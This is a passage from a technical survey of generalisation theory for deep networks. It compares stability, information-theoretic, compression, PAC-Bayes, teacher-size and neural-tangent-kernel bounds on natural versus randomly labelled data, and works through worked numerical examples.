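The follow-up, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), examines which algorithms do allow tight bounds. It shows that some inductive biases make an algorithm unstable and so rule out tight bounds on average over a family of distributions. For a class of large VC dimension $d$ and at most $\sqrt{d}/10$ examples, there is a set of favoured functions for which every estimate is wrong by at least 25 percentage points with a probability of at least one sixth. A tight bound does exist whenever removing several training examples hardly changes the algorithm's loss. The paper's slides list as an open question whether a single quantity is both necessary and sufficient for tight bounds.

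### Average-case stability

Uniform stability considers the worst possible training set, so it has the same value for natural and random labels. Average-case stability instead considers training sets drawn from the actual distribution. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set $S$ with its $i$-th example $z_i$ replaced by a new one. Then, averaged over $i$,

$$\mathbb{E}[L_D(A(S)) - L_S(A(S))] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S^{(i)}), z_i) - \ell(A(S), z_i)\big]$$

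The left side is the expected generalisation gap. The two sides are equal because $z_i$ is a new example for a model trained on $S^{(i)}$. When the small Inception network fits its training data, the right side is about 0.14 on natural labels and 0.9 on random ones.

Average-case stability therefore separates the two cases perfectly, but only because it is the generalisation gap in another form. It becomes useful when we can calculate it from how the algorithm works, which is easy in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. With natural labels, leaving out one training example lowers the classifier's score on that example from 36 to about 4, and the prediction is still correct. With random labels, the score drops from 32 to about zero, and the prediction becomes a guess. Stability explains the difference here, even though uniform convergence fails and the norms are almost equal.

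Nobody has a comparable calculation for a deep network on photographs. *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (2026) describes later work on stochastic gradient descent that replaced uniform stability with data-dependent and on-average versions, which need weaker assumptions and give faster rates when noise is low. The low-noise condition could help separate natural labels from random ones, since no model can achieve a low loss on new data with random labels, but it does not explain why a low loss is achievable on photographs.

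Several papers study the stability of networks that interpolate, meaning that they fit the training data exactly. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) considers deep networks that do this with the smallest possible norm. If their stability constant shrinks as any negative power of $n$, the generalisation gap tends to zero, but showing that different training sets give similar predictions requires a rate faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ordinary training need not find the smallest-norm fit, so these results may not describe the networks in the randomisation experiments. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) notes that classical stability bounds are often vacuous or insensitive for interpolating models. The informative bounds tend to apply only to specific training rules and depend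 on the step size and the number of passes through the data.

### Information about the training set in the weights

A network that has memorised its training set should contain more information about it than one that has learned a general rule. The mutual information $I(S;W)$ between the training set $S$ and the trained weights $W$ measures how much knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved in 2017 that, for a loss between 0 and 1, the expected generalisation gap is at most

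$$\sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}}$$

with $I$ measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Anyone who has the images and a network that fits their random labels can recover all $n$ labels. With ten classes, the weights must therefore contain at least $n \ln 10$ nats of information about the training set, which makes the bound at least 107 per cent. For natural labels, a bound of 20 per cent on CIFAR-10 would require the weights to contain at most roughly 5,800 bits of information about the 50,000 training examples, or about a ninth of a bit for each.

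It is hard to prove that the weights contain so little information about the training set. If training is deterministic and the data are continuous, the mutual information can be infinite, because tiny differences in the weights can encode the whole training set. *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization* (2022) notes that information-theoretic bounds are often vacuous in realistic settings, require modified training or are hard to compute.

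Conditional mutual information, which Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou introduced in 2020, cannot be infinite. Its definition starts with $n$ pairs of examples, and a coin flip for each pair decides which example to train on. It measures how much information the trained network contains about the coin flips, which is at most one bit per pair.

Suppose we look only at whether each prediction is right. A network that interpolates makes no errors on its training set, so if it gets one example of a pair wrong, it must have been trained on the other. With the error rates of the small Inception network, this happens for about 14 per cent of pairs with natural labels and 90 per cent with random ones. The measure separates the two cases, but calculating it this way requires labelled examples that the network has not seen, which makes it another way of measuring test error.

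Many of these quantities are closely related. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) proves that many definitions of stability, including one based on mutual information, fall into two families, and that the definitions within each family are equivalent. Only one family's definitions depend on the data distribution. This distinction probably matters more for the contrast between natural and random labels than the choice of definition within a family.

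### Bounds summed along the training path

Instead of measuring the information in the final weights, theorists can add up how much each training step could reveal. This works if training includes random noise, as in stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, g_t + \sigma_t\, \xi_t$$

Here $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. Replacing one of $n$ training examples changes the average gradient by about $1/n$ of a single example's gradient. If the noise is large enough, it hides most of this change.

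Jian Li, Xuanyuan Luo and Mingda Qiao used this idea in 2020 to combine stability with PAC-Bayes methods. For a bounded loss, their bound on the expected gap has the form

$$\frac{C}{n}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\, G_t}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $G_t$ is the average squared length of the individual training examples' gradients at step $t$. This quantity depends on the labels. Once a network fits an example well, that example's gradient becomes small and adds little to the sum. Random labels take longer to fit, so large gradients persist for more steps. Li, Luo and Qiao reported that their bound distinguished randomly labelled data from normal data in experiments.

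This is better evidence than a difference in training time alone, because a theorem connects the sum of gradients to the error on new data. The harder test is whether the bound is small on natural labels. The bound also requires added noise, which ordinary stochastic gradient descent does not have, and reducing the noise to bring the two procedures closer makes the bound larger. The bound does not explain why networks fit natural labels quickly.

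The sum also keeps growing as training continues, even if the network has stopped improving. Langevin training that runs for long enough approaches the Gibbs algorithm, which picks a model at random but strongly favours those with a low training loss. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (Maurer, 2025) bounds the error of this end state without following the training path. The bound shrinks as the prior gives more total weight to models whose training error is no higher than the chosen model's.

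This total weight must be tiny for a typical random labelling. A classifier that fits one labelling of the training images exactly cannot fit another, so the weights of the $10^{50{,}000}$ possible labellings of the CIFAR-10 training set sum to one. A small bound for natural labels would require a prior that gives them far more weight than a typical labelling, and the theorist must choose that prior before seeing any of the labels.

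## Bounds from compression and PAC-Bayes

A file format can supply a prior that favours some labellings before anyone has seen the labels, because it gives more weight to networks that fit into short files. A trained network with a short file therefore has a small bound. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that such bounds already account for the contrast between natural and random labels, and that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The bounds do separate the two cases, and some are informative for large networks. But they depend on measuring how well a trained network compresses, and don't explain why networks trained on photographs with natural labels compress well.

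### The countable-hypothesis bound

Suppose that, before seeing the training set, we give each classifier $h$ in a countable list a weight $P(h)$, and that the weights add up to at most 1. Then, except with probability $\delta$, every classifier in the list satisfies

$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

If all classifiers have equal weight, $1/P(h)$ is the size of the class, and the formula is almost the same as the classical one for finite classes. Unequal weights tighten the bound for some classifiers and loosen it for others. The proof follows the classical argument, except that each classifier gets its own gap $t(h)$ instead of a shared $t$. We choose $t(h)$ so that Hoeffding's bound on the chance of a larger gap, $e^{-2nt(h)^2}$, equals $P(h)\,\delta$. Solving for $t(h)$ gives the square root above, and the chances for all classifiers add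 up to at most $\delta$.

Training can then pick any classifier in the list by any method. The bound also remains valid if the prior favours the wrong classifiers, but it becomes large.

Let $K(h)$ be the length in bits of the file that describes $h$. If no file is the beginning of another, the weights $2^{-K(h)}$ add up to at most 1, so they can serve as the prior $P(h)$, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ equals $K(h)\ln 2$. Ordinary files can break this condition, so their lengths need a small correction, about 27 bits for a file of 10,000 bits. The ideal $K(h)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces $h$. Nobody can compute that in general, but the size of any file that describes $h$ is an upper limit on it, up to a small constant. The file can leave out the architecture and the code that runs the network, because neither depends on the training data.

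A short description leads to a small bound because there are few short descriptions, and a small set of candidates is unlikely to include one that fits 50,000 labels by luck.

### Natural and random labels in bits

With ten classes, each random label contains $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, so random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images contain about 166,000 bits. The table gives the complexity term for files of different lengths, ignoring $\delta$.

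| Description of the network | Bits | Complexity term | Sharper bound for a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly compressible network | 10,000 | 0.26 | 13 per cent |
| One bit per training image | 50,000 | 0.59 | 50 per cent |
| Network that has memorised random labels | 166,000 | 1.07 | 90 per cent |
| All weights of the small Inception network at 32 bits each | 53 million | 19 | 100 per cent |

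The last column uses a better inequality for networks with zero training error. A classifier with a true error of $p$ labels all $n$ training examples correctly with probability $(1-p)^n$. If we use this in place of Hoeffding's inequality, the bound becomes

$$L_D(h) \le 1 - 2^{-K(h)/n}$$

For random labels this gives 90 per cent, which is the true error. The small Inception network had a test error of 14.25 per cent on natural labels, and a guarantee matching that error would require a description of about 11,000 bits, which is less than 1.4 kilobytes, or 0.007 bits per weight.

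Almost no random labelling has a description much shorter than 166,000 bits, by the counting argument given earlier. At most about one labelling in a million has a file at least 20 bits shorter than that, whatever file format we choose in advance.

Partly corrupted labels are a harder test for the bound. Suppose each label has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random class, so that 18 per cent of labels end up wrong. Even if the natural labels are known, recording which labels changed and what they became takes about 1.25 bits per image. A network that fits the whole training set therefore needs at least about 62,500 bits, and the bound on its error is at least 58 per cent. Yet its error on new images with the same corruption could in principle be as low as 18 per cent. The bound separates natural labels from fully random ones, but it can greatly overstate the harm done by memorising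 some wrong labels.

### What the PAC-Bayes divergence measures

PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a distribution $Q$ over networks, chosen after training. For each prediction, we draw a network at random from $Q$. Write $L_S(Q)$ and $L_D(Q)$ for the average training error and true error of these networks. Except with probability $\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$L_D(Q) \le L_S(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

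The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the average of $\ln\big(Q(h)/P(h)\big)$ over networks $h$ drawn from $Q$. It measures the information needed to get from the prior $P$ to $Q$. It is zero if training leaves $Q$ equal to $P$, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ if $Q$ puts all its probability on a single network $h$.

Spreading $Q$ over many networks lowers the divergence. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to $2^{20{,}000}$ networks. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is 20,000 bits. If $2^{10{,}000}$ of them do equally well and $Q$ picks among these uniformly at random, the divergence is only 10,000 bits.

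For continuous weights, the spread of $Q$ is the noise that each weight can tolerate. Under a Gaussian prior, a weight that must be set to a precision of a thousandth of the prior's standard deviation adds about 9 bits, plus an amount that depends on how far it has moved from the prior's centre. A weight that has not moved and can vary as freely as under the prior adds nothing. Flat regions of the training loss can therefore lead to small bounds even for networks with millions of weights.

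The divergence depends directly on the labels when $Q$ is the prior restricted to networks that fit the training set perfectly. It is then $\ln(1/P(S))$, where $P(S)$ is the probability that randomly drawn weights give every training image its label. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that in this case $P(S)$ is at most roughly $e^{-n\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the true error. The error is therefore low if random weights fit the labels unusually often.

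Wilson uses this quantity to address partly corrupted labels. A Gaussian process, a kernel method with an explicit prior over functions, can fit CIFAR-10 perfectly when some labels are corrupted. As the number of corrupted labels grows, $P(S)$ falls and the test error rises steadily, much as it does for neural networks. This shows that the pattern is not peculiar to neural networks and that the bound rises with the test error, though not that the size of the bound matches the error.

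### Guarantees for image classifiers

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used Gaussians for both $P$ and $Q$. They centred the prior $P$ on the network's random starting weights, which don't depend on the data. Starting from the trained weights, they ran gradient descent on the bound to adjust the centre of $Q$ and the amount of noise on each weight.

The divergence for natural labels was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits for a network with 471,000 weights. For random labels it was 201,131 nats, or about 290,000 bits. The 55,000 random labels were binary and so contain 55,000 bits, which means the method overstated the information needed to memorise them about fivefold. It may well overstate the information in networks trained on natural labels too. If so, better distributions could tighten the bound of 16.1 per cent.

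The bound rose only from 16.1 to 22.3 per cent when the network grew from 471,000 to 2.4 million weights, and the test error of the noisy network stayed near 3.5 per cent. On natural labels, the original trained network remained well inside the region of weight space that $Q$ covered. On random labels, optimising the bound moved the weights considerably, and the noisy network's training error rose above 10 per cent. These results support the hypothesis behind the method that training on natural labels finds weights surrounded by a large volume of nearly equally good ones.

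The guarantee is for the noisy network, and it is difficult to make it apply more closely to the original one. *Studying generalization in deep learning via PAC-Bayes* (Džiugaite, Roy and colleagues, 2019) notes that studying ordinary stochastic gradient descent requires a $Q$ concentrated near the trained weights. Concentrating $Q$ usually increases the divergence, which is one reason many such bounds are vacuous.

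Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge, Behnam Neyshabur and Yi Zhang compressed the trained network instead. In 2018 they showed that noise added at one layer tends to shrink as it passes through later layers. We can therefore replace a layer with a simpler one that has slightly different outputs, without changing the final answer much. For a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10, this gave bounds for the compressed network that were orders of magnitude smaller than earlier norm-based ones, but still vacuous.

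Zhou and colleagues obtained the first informative bound for ImageNet by pruning the trained network (setting many weights to zero) and quantising the remaining weights (rounding them to a few allowed values). They also found that networks that overfit more took more bits to describe.

Lotfi and colleagues restricted training from the start. They kept the random starting weights $w_0$ and trained only a short list of numbers $\theta$:

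$$w = w_0 + M\theta$$

The matrix $M$ is random but fixed in advance, so anyone with the random seed can rebuild both $M$ and $w_0$. The file then needs to contain only the quantised and compressed $\theta$.

The table gives the bounds whose priors use no training labels. All figures are percentages. The last column is a reference point because compression can change the error.

| Source | Dataset | Network that the bound covers | Bound | Error for comparison |
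|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | Trained network with random noise | 16.1 | 3.4, same noisy network |
| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST | Pruned and quantised LeNet-5 | 46 | about 1, uncompressed |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | Pruned and quantised MobileNet | 96.5 | about 30, uncompressed |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Quantised network trained through $\theta$ | 58.2 | 14.25, small Inception |

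Random guessing on ImageNet has an error of 99.9 per cent, so a bound of 96.5 per cent proves that the network has learned something, but it guarantees an accuracy of only 3.5 per cent. None of the bounds in the table covers an ordinary trained network at full precision.

Wilson replies that networks trained by adjusting only a short list of numbers often perform nearly as well as ordinary ones, so a bound for them is of practical interest. We can also transfer such a bound to the original network. The original's error is at most the compressed copy's error plus the rate at which the two disagree, which we can measure on new images without labels. If they rarely disagree, the bound's restriction to a compressed network is a minor objection, and its size is a more serious one.

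### Language models

The method needs two changes for language models, because the loss on a token has no upper limit and the tokens in a document depend on one another. In 2024, Lotfi and co-authors limited the loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into every prediction, and handled the dependence by treating each document as one independent example. For a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained in a compressed form, they guaranteed a loss of at most about 12.1 bits per token. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits, and an ordinary GPT-2 of this size reaches roughly 4.5. The bound was vacuous for the ordinary, uncompressed model.

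A second paper by Lotfi and co-authors from the same year counts tokens instead of documents, which makes $n$ far larger and allows much longer descriptions. It gives informative bounds for quantised models with up to 70 billion weights. These models are close to the ones people use, which weakens the objection that the bounds cover only badly degraded copies. However, the guarantee applies to newly drawn next tokens in contexts that already occur in the training text, and doesn't directly cover new documents.

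The same paper includes a comparison similar to the one between natural and random labels. GPT-2 models trained on number sequences kept their performance on structured sequences when compressed, but quickly lost it on random ones. This supports the view that compression removes memorised detail before it removes general rules.

Marc Finzi and co-authors extended the token-based approach in 2025 to models trained with the most efficient balance of model size and data, commonly estimated at about 20 training tokens per weight. At four bits per weight, the model's description takes 0.2 bits per token, the same ratio as 10,000 bits for 50,000 images. The ratio stays constant as models grow, but quantisation degrades larger models less, and their loss varies less from token to token. The bound on the generalisation gap therefore shrinks with scale.

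These results are less informative about memorisation than those for image classifiers. Many language models have fewer weights than training tokens and are trained on most of the text only once, so they do not fit all their training examples perfectly.

### Priors fitted to part of the data

The prior that minimises the expected divergence is the average of the distributions $Q$ that the method would produce from all possible training sets. The expected divergence is then the mutual information between the training set and the weights. Calculating this prior requires knowing the data distribution, but training on part of the sample gives an approximation. The bound then uses only the remaining examples, so $n$ is smaller, but the divergence can fall much more.

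Bounds with such priors still separate natural from random labels. Suppose we fit the prior to 25,000 randomly labelled images and compute the bound on the other 25,000. The first half contains no information about the labels of the second, so memorising the second half's labels still requires about 83,000 bits. The ratio of bits to examples is unchanged, so the complexity term is again 1.07.

With natural labels, training on the first half of the data may already produce a good classifier. The divergence then measures only what the network learns from the second half, and the bound is small because the prior does well on examples it has not seen. The bound does not explain how the network learned to generalise from the first half.

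Lotfi and colleagues obtain an error bound of 16.6 per cent for CIFAR-10, which Wilson cites as evidence that these guarantees can be surprisingly tight. However, that bound uses a prior that depends on the training data. Without such a prior, their bound is 58.2 per cent, about four times the small Inception network's test error.

### Whether short descriptions explain low error

Wilson writes that PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds "clearly pass" the test posed by Zhang and colleagues, because the bounds differ between natural and random labels. They do differ, and some also meet the harder requirement of being informative on natural labels.

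Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the bounds are tight only if models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior. The link to generalisation therefore depends on an assumption about the learning problem. They note that Lotfi and colleagues supply this assumption by appealing to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets.

The objection is right about explanation but does not affect the guarantee. Once we have compressed a network to 10,000 bits, the theorem bounds its error, assuming only that the photographs were sampled independently. We need the further assumption about photographs only to predict, before training, that the network will compress so well.

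Description length also depends on the file format. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a suitable format can give any single hypothesis a short description. The theorem rules out choosing the format after seeing the labels, but it doesn't explain why a format chosen beforehand should suit photographs.

Wilson answers that the choice hardly matters, because a translation program can convert one format into another. Such a program would typically take up kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to the terabytes of data used to train large language models, but not for CIFAR-10, the dataset in the experiment that gave rise to the puzzle. For the bound to match the small Inception network's error, the whole description can be only 11,000 bits long, and one kilobyte is already about 8,000 bits. A ten-kilobyte translation program would by itself raise the bound to about 67 per cent.

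Ordinary training minimises the loss, not the compressed size of the network, so the training objective alone does not explain why trained networks are compressible. Wilson suggests that larger networks have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions, but calls the reason an open question. Researchers dispute whether a bias towards simple functions explains the success of neural networks, and experiments with randomly sampled weights give more direct evidence on this than the bounds do.

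The description would also have to grow with the training set at a particular rate. For a perfect fit, the sharper bound is roughly proportional to $K/n$. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiments, the test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$. For the bound to fall at the same rate, $K$ must grow as $n^{0.57}$, so 16 times as many examples should make the description about five times as long. A network would improve faster than this if it found one short, fixed rule, and would not improve at all if it memorised every example, because $K$ would then be proportional to $n$.

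### Teacher size as a measure of data complexity

Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, try to derive low error from a property of the data instead of measuring the trained network. A teacher is any network that does the task well, even if no one has found it. Their measure $C(\epsilon)$ is the number of weights in the smallest teacher whose error is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

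A small teacher makes good fits common among random networks. Suppose each weight can take one of $q$ values and a teacher with $m$ weights makes no errors. If we draw the weights of a network of the same size at random, the chance of drawing exactly the teacher's weights is $q^{-m}$. The probability $P(S)$ that random weights fit the training labels is therefore at least $q^{-m}$, and the divergence for a random perfect fit is at most $m \ln q$. The learner doesn't need to find the teacher or have any information about it. A larger network can also contain the teacher, but the bound is then larger because the weights must also keep the surplus units from having any effect.

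If each weight takes one of 16 possible values, it needs four bits, so a teacher with a budget of 11,000 bits can have about 2,800 weights. Even a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has about 30,000. Nobody has exhibited a perfect teacher of the required size.

The theorem therefore allows for imperfect teachers. It considers a network sampled by the Gibbs algorithm, which favours a low training error. If the best possible error is zero, the sampled network's error is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most the minimum over $\epsilon$ of

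$$\epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon\, C(\epsilon)}{n}}$$

A larger teacher lowers $\epsilon$ but raises $C(\epsilon)$. If $C(\epsilon)$ grows as $\epsilon^{-p}$, the error at the best balance falls as $n^{-1/(p+1)}$. For $p = 9$, an example in the slides for a talk by Dziugaite and Roy, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many examples and a teacher with 512 times as many weights.

Conversely, if the error falls more slowly than the formula predicts for some $p$, the data must be more complex than $\epsilon^{-p}$. For the MNIST exponent of 0.43, $p$ must be at least about 1.3, so halving the error requires a teacher with at least about 2.5 times as many weights. This assumes that ordinary training improves with more data at least as fast as the Gibbs algorithm would.

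There is little numerical evidence so far. In the slides, Dziugaite and Roy describe a teacher for MNIST with three hidden units, 3,167 weights and an error of 14.5 per cent. The bound would be 37.4 per cent if four bits per weight were enough to preserve that error, but they had not tested this. They acknowledge that their estimate of the chance of a good fit is naive, and that the bounds are tightest when the student, the network we train, is no larger than the teacher. The bounds are therefore loosest for the heavily overparameterised networks in the randomisation experiments.

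Teacher size alone does not separate natural labels from random ones. Every classifier has an error of 90 per cent on random labels, which is the best possible, so the smallest network is already as good a teacher as any and $C(\epsilon)$ is as low as it can be. The full bound is still high for random labels because it adds the teacher's own error. To predict a low error on photographs, we need to know that some small network classifies them well. The theorem assumes that such a network exists, and according to the slides there is "no good way (yet) of modelling real data" from which to derive this.

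## Solvable models in which the difference is proved

The theorem about teachers assumes that some small network can do the task, which is hard to check from the training data. For certain very wide networks, theorists have proved a bound on the error that doesn't need this assumption. They can calculate it before training starts, from the training images and labels alone. The bound is small for labels that follow a smooth pattern and large for random ones.

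### Training with a fixed kernel

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r \max\{\langle w_r, x\rangle,\ 0\}$$

Each output weight $a_r$ is set to +1 or −1 at random and never changes. The incoming weights $w_r$ start as small random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the squared error. All inputs have length 1, and the two classes are labelled +1 and −1.

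If the hidden layer is wide enough, training becomes simple enough to solve:

1. Each unit supplies only a tiny part of the output, so the units can fit the labels together although each one moves very little. The distance that any one unit moves shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$.
2. A unit is on for an image when $\langle w_r, x\rangle$ is positive. Because the weights barely move, nearly every unit stays on for the same images throughout training.
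3. With the on-off pattern unchanged, the output is a linear function of the weights. An adjustment that raises the output for image $j$ also raises it for image $i$, in proportion to a kernel: $$H_{ij} = \langle x_i, x_j\rangle\, \frac{\pi - \arccos\langle x_i, x_j\rangle}{2\pi}$$ This is the similarity of the two images multiplied by the share of random units that are on for both.
4. The kernel stays the same from step to step, so the outputs $u$ on the training images follow the rule $u_{k+1} = u_k + \eta H (y - u_k)$, where $y$ is the list of labels and $\eta$ the step size.

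This is the fixed-kernel regime. The random starting weights determine the network's features, and training only decides how to combine them.

The eigenvectors of $H$ show which labels are easy to fit. An eigenvector $v_i$ is a pattern of values over the training images that $H$ multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. We can write any list of labels as a weighted sum of these patterns. Each training step multiplies the error along $v_i$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$, so the network fits patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

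Patterns with small eigenvalues also require the weights to move further. When training has fitted all the labels, the squared distance between the weights and their starting values is approximately

$$y^\top H^{-1} y = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\langle v_i, y\rangle^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Networks that stay within a given distance of their starting weights form a class with low Rademacher complexity, so the classical argument applies to that class. Arora and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error on new data is at most

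$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1} y}{n}}$$

plus a term that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The number of hidden units does not appear in the bound.

### A worked example

This example has 1,000 training images. Every diagonal entry of $H$ is 1/2, so the eigenvalues add up to 500. We assume that ten of them are 40 and the other 990 are about 0.10. Each label is +1 or −1, so the squared length of the label vector is 1,000. The table ignores the small extra term in the bound.

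| Share of squared length in the top ten directions | $y^\top H^{-1}y$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9 per cent | 999/40 + 1/0.101 ≈ 35 | 0.26 |
| 99 per cent | 990/40 + 10/0.101 ≈ 124 | 0.50 |
| 1 per cent (random labels) | 10/40 + 990/0.101 ≈ 9,800 | 4.4 |

With random labels, each of the 1,000 directions receives on average a thousandth of the label vector's squared length. Almost all of that squared length falls on directions with small eigenvalues, and the bound of 4.4 is vacuous.

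Random labels give a vacuous bound for other images too. Averaged over all random labellings, $y^\top H^{-1}y$ equals the sum of $1/\lambda_i$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to $n/2$, so this sum is at least $2n$ and the bound is typically 2 or more.

The middle row shows how closely natural labels must align with the top ten directions for the bound to be useful. Moving 0.9 per cent of the squared length out of those directions raises the bound from 26 per cent to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

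The same eigenvalues explain why random labels take longer to fit. With a step size of 0.01, the error shrinks by 40 per cent per step in the top ten directions and by 0.1 per cent in the others. After ten steps, the squared error on the labels in the first row is down to about 0.1 per cent of its starting value. Random labels need about 3,400 steps to reach that level. The difference is much smaller in real networks, partly because an image counts as correctly classified long before its squared error reaches zero. Attri and Guth, for example, measured a roughly threefold difference.

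### Measurements on real images

Arora and colleagues calculated $H$ for 10,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10 and for 10,000 from two classes of MNIST. In both, the natural labels lay mainly along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly across all the eigenvectors. They also constructed labels that lay entirely along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and a network with 10,000 hidden units fitted these extremely slowly.

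They then replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, in both the training and the test data. The complexity measure rose with this share and nearly matched the trend in test error. The measure requires no training, so longer training can't explain the rise, though it might explain changes in the norms and margins of trained networks.

The theory also identifies some rules that produce well-aligned labels. If each label is the real number $\langle\beta, x\rangle^p$, where $p$ is 1 or an even number and $\beta$ has length 1, then $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is at most $9p^2$ however many examples there are. The bound is then at most about $4.2p/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 examples, this is 4.2 per cent for a linear rule and 42 per cent for a tenth power, which varies more sharply. Sums of such rules are learnable too. But nobody has derived the labels of photographs from rules of this kind, so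 the alignment of natural labels is known only from measurement.

The proofs also require very wide networks. The theorem about training speed needs a width that grows at least as $n^7$, where $n$ is the number of training images. For 10,000 images that is $10^{28}$ units, before counting other factors that increase it. The experiments used 10,000 units. The theory still agreed with them at widths far below those the proof covers, which suggests that the proof requires more width than necessary but doesn't show how far we can rely on the formula.

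### Deep networks

Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for fully connected networks with $L$ layers, all of which are trained. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is

$$L\,\sqrt{\frac{y^\top \Theta^{-1} y}{n}}$$

The matrix $\Theta$ contains the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. The kernel measures how similar two images are by comparing the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its weights.

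Their proof instead uses the fact that a wide network is almost linear in its weights near its random starting point, so gradient descent does nearly as well as the best linear combination of the starting features. The algorithm uses each training example only once, so the network's error on an example just before training on it is an unbiased estimate of its true error at that step. Averaging over all steps gives a guarantee for a network picked from a random step.

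This argument avoids uniform convergence over a large class, but it doesn't cover the networks in the randomisation experiments, which memorised their labels over many passes. The required width again grows as $n^7$.

Cao and Gu evaluated the square root for a five-layer network that separates the digits 3 and 8 in MNIST. It was small for natural labels, rose as they flipped more labels at random, and could exceed 1 when they flipped half, which makes the labels purely random. The calculation left out the factor $L$ and the constants, so it shows that the measure rises with label noise, as it should, but not that the full bound is informative.

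### Kernel machines that fit noise

We can also use a kernel directly, without a network. A kernel machine that interpolates predicts

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i K(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = K^{-1} y$$

where $K(x, x_i)$ is the similarity between a new input and a training input, and the matrix $K$ holds the similarities between all pairs of training inputs. Among the functions that the kernel can build, this is the exact fit with the smallest norm. Its squared norm is $y^\top K^{-1} y$, the same expression as in the bound for wide networks.

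In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) tested kernel machines on six real datasets. As the machines came to fit the training data exactly, test error stayed stable or kept falling, and stopping training early helped little or not at all. On MNIST, machines that fitted every label still did well above chance when 80 per cent of the labels were corrupted.

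The norm was a poor guide to test error in these results. In an artificial problem with two well-separated clusters, corrupting 1 per cent of the labels increased the norm more than tenfold, yet the test error stayed at the lowest level the noise allowed. Belkin and colleagues prove that with noisy labels and a Gaussian kernel, the norm of any function that fits the data with some margin grows almost exponentially with the number of examples. Most norm-based bounds therefore grow without limit as examples are added, while the measured error stays close to the best possible.

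Like the compression bounds, the bound for wide networks greatly overstates the harm done by memorising some wrong labels. In the worked example, replacing 10 per cent of the well-aligned labels with random ones raises the bound from 0.26 to about 1.9, although a classifier that followed the underlying pattern would be wrong on only 5 per cent of new labels.

Belkin and colleagues also counted how many passes through the data the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels needed to reach zero classification error. The Gaussian kernel is smooth, while the Laplacian has a sharp peak where two inputs coincide. The TIMIT dataset contains speech sounds.

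| Dataset | Laplacian, natural labels | Laplacian, random labels | Gaussian, natural labels | Gaussian, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 7 | 20 | 873 |
| SVHN | 8 | 21 | 46 | 1,066 |
| TIMIT | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |

The Laplacian kernel memorises random labels almost as easily as a neural network does, while the Gaussian kernel does so only with great difficulty. Yet the two kernels had similar test errors on natural labels, so resistance to memorising random labels does not explain why they generalise on natural ones.

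A kernel machine is equivalent to a two-layer network whose first layer is fixed. Belkin and colleagues infer that depth is unlikely to play a significant role in why models can fit their training data perfectly and still generalise well. The inference is convincing, but it doesn't explain why the small Inception network is so much more accurate on CIFAR-10 than a network with one hidden layer.

### When fitting noise does little harm

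A model that fits noisy labels exactly has to store the noise in its weights. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when a linear model can do this and still predict accurately. The labels are real numbers, $y = \langle\theta^*, x\rangle$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The model has more weights than examples, and the learner picks the exact fit with the smallest norm.

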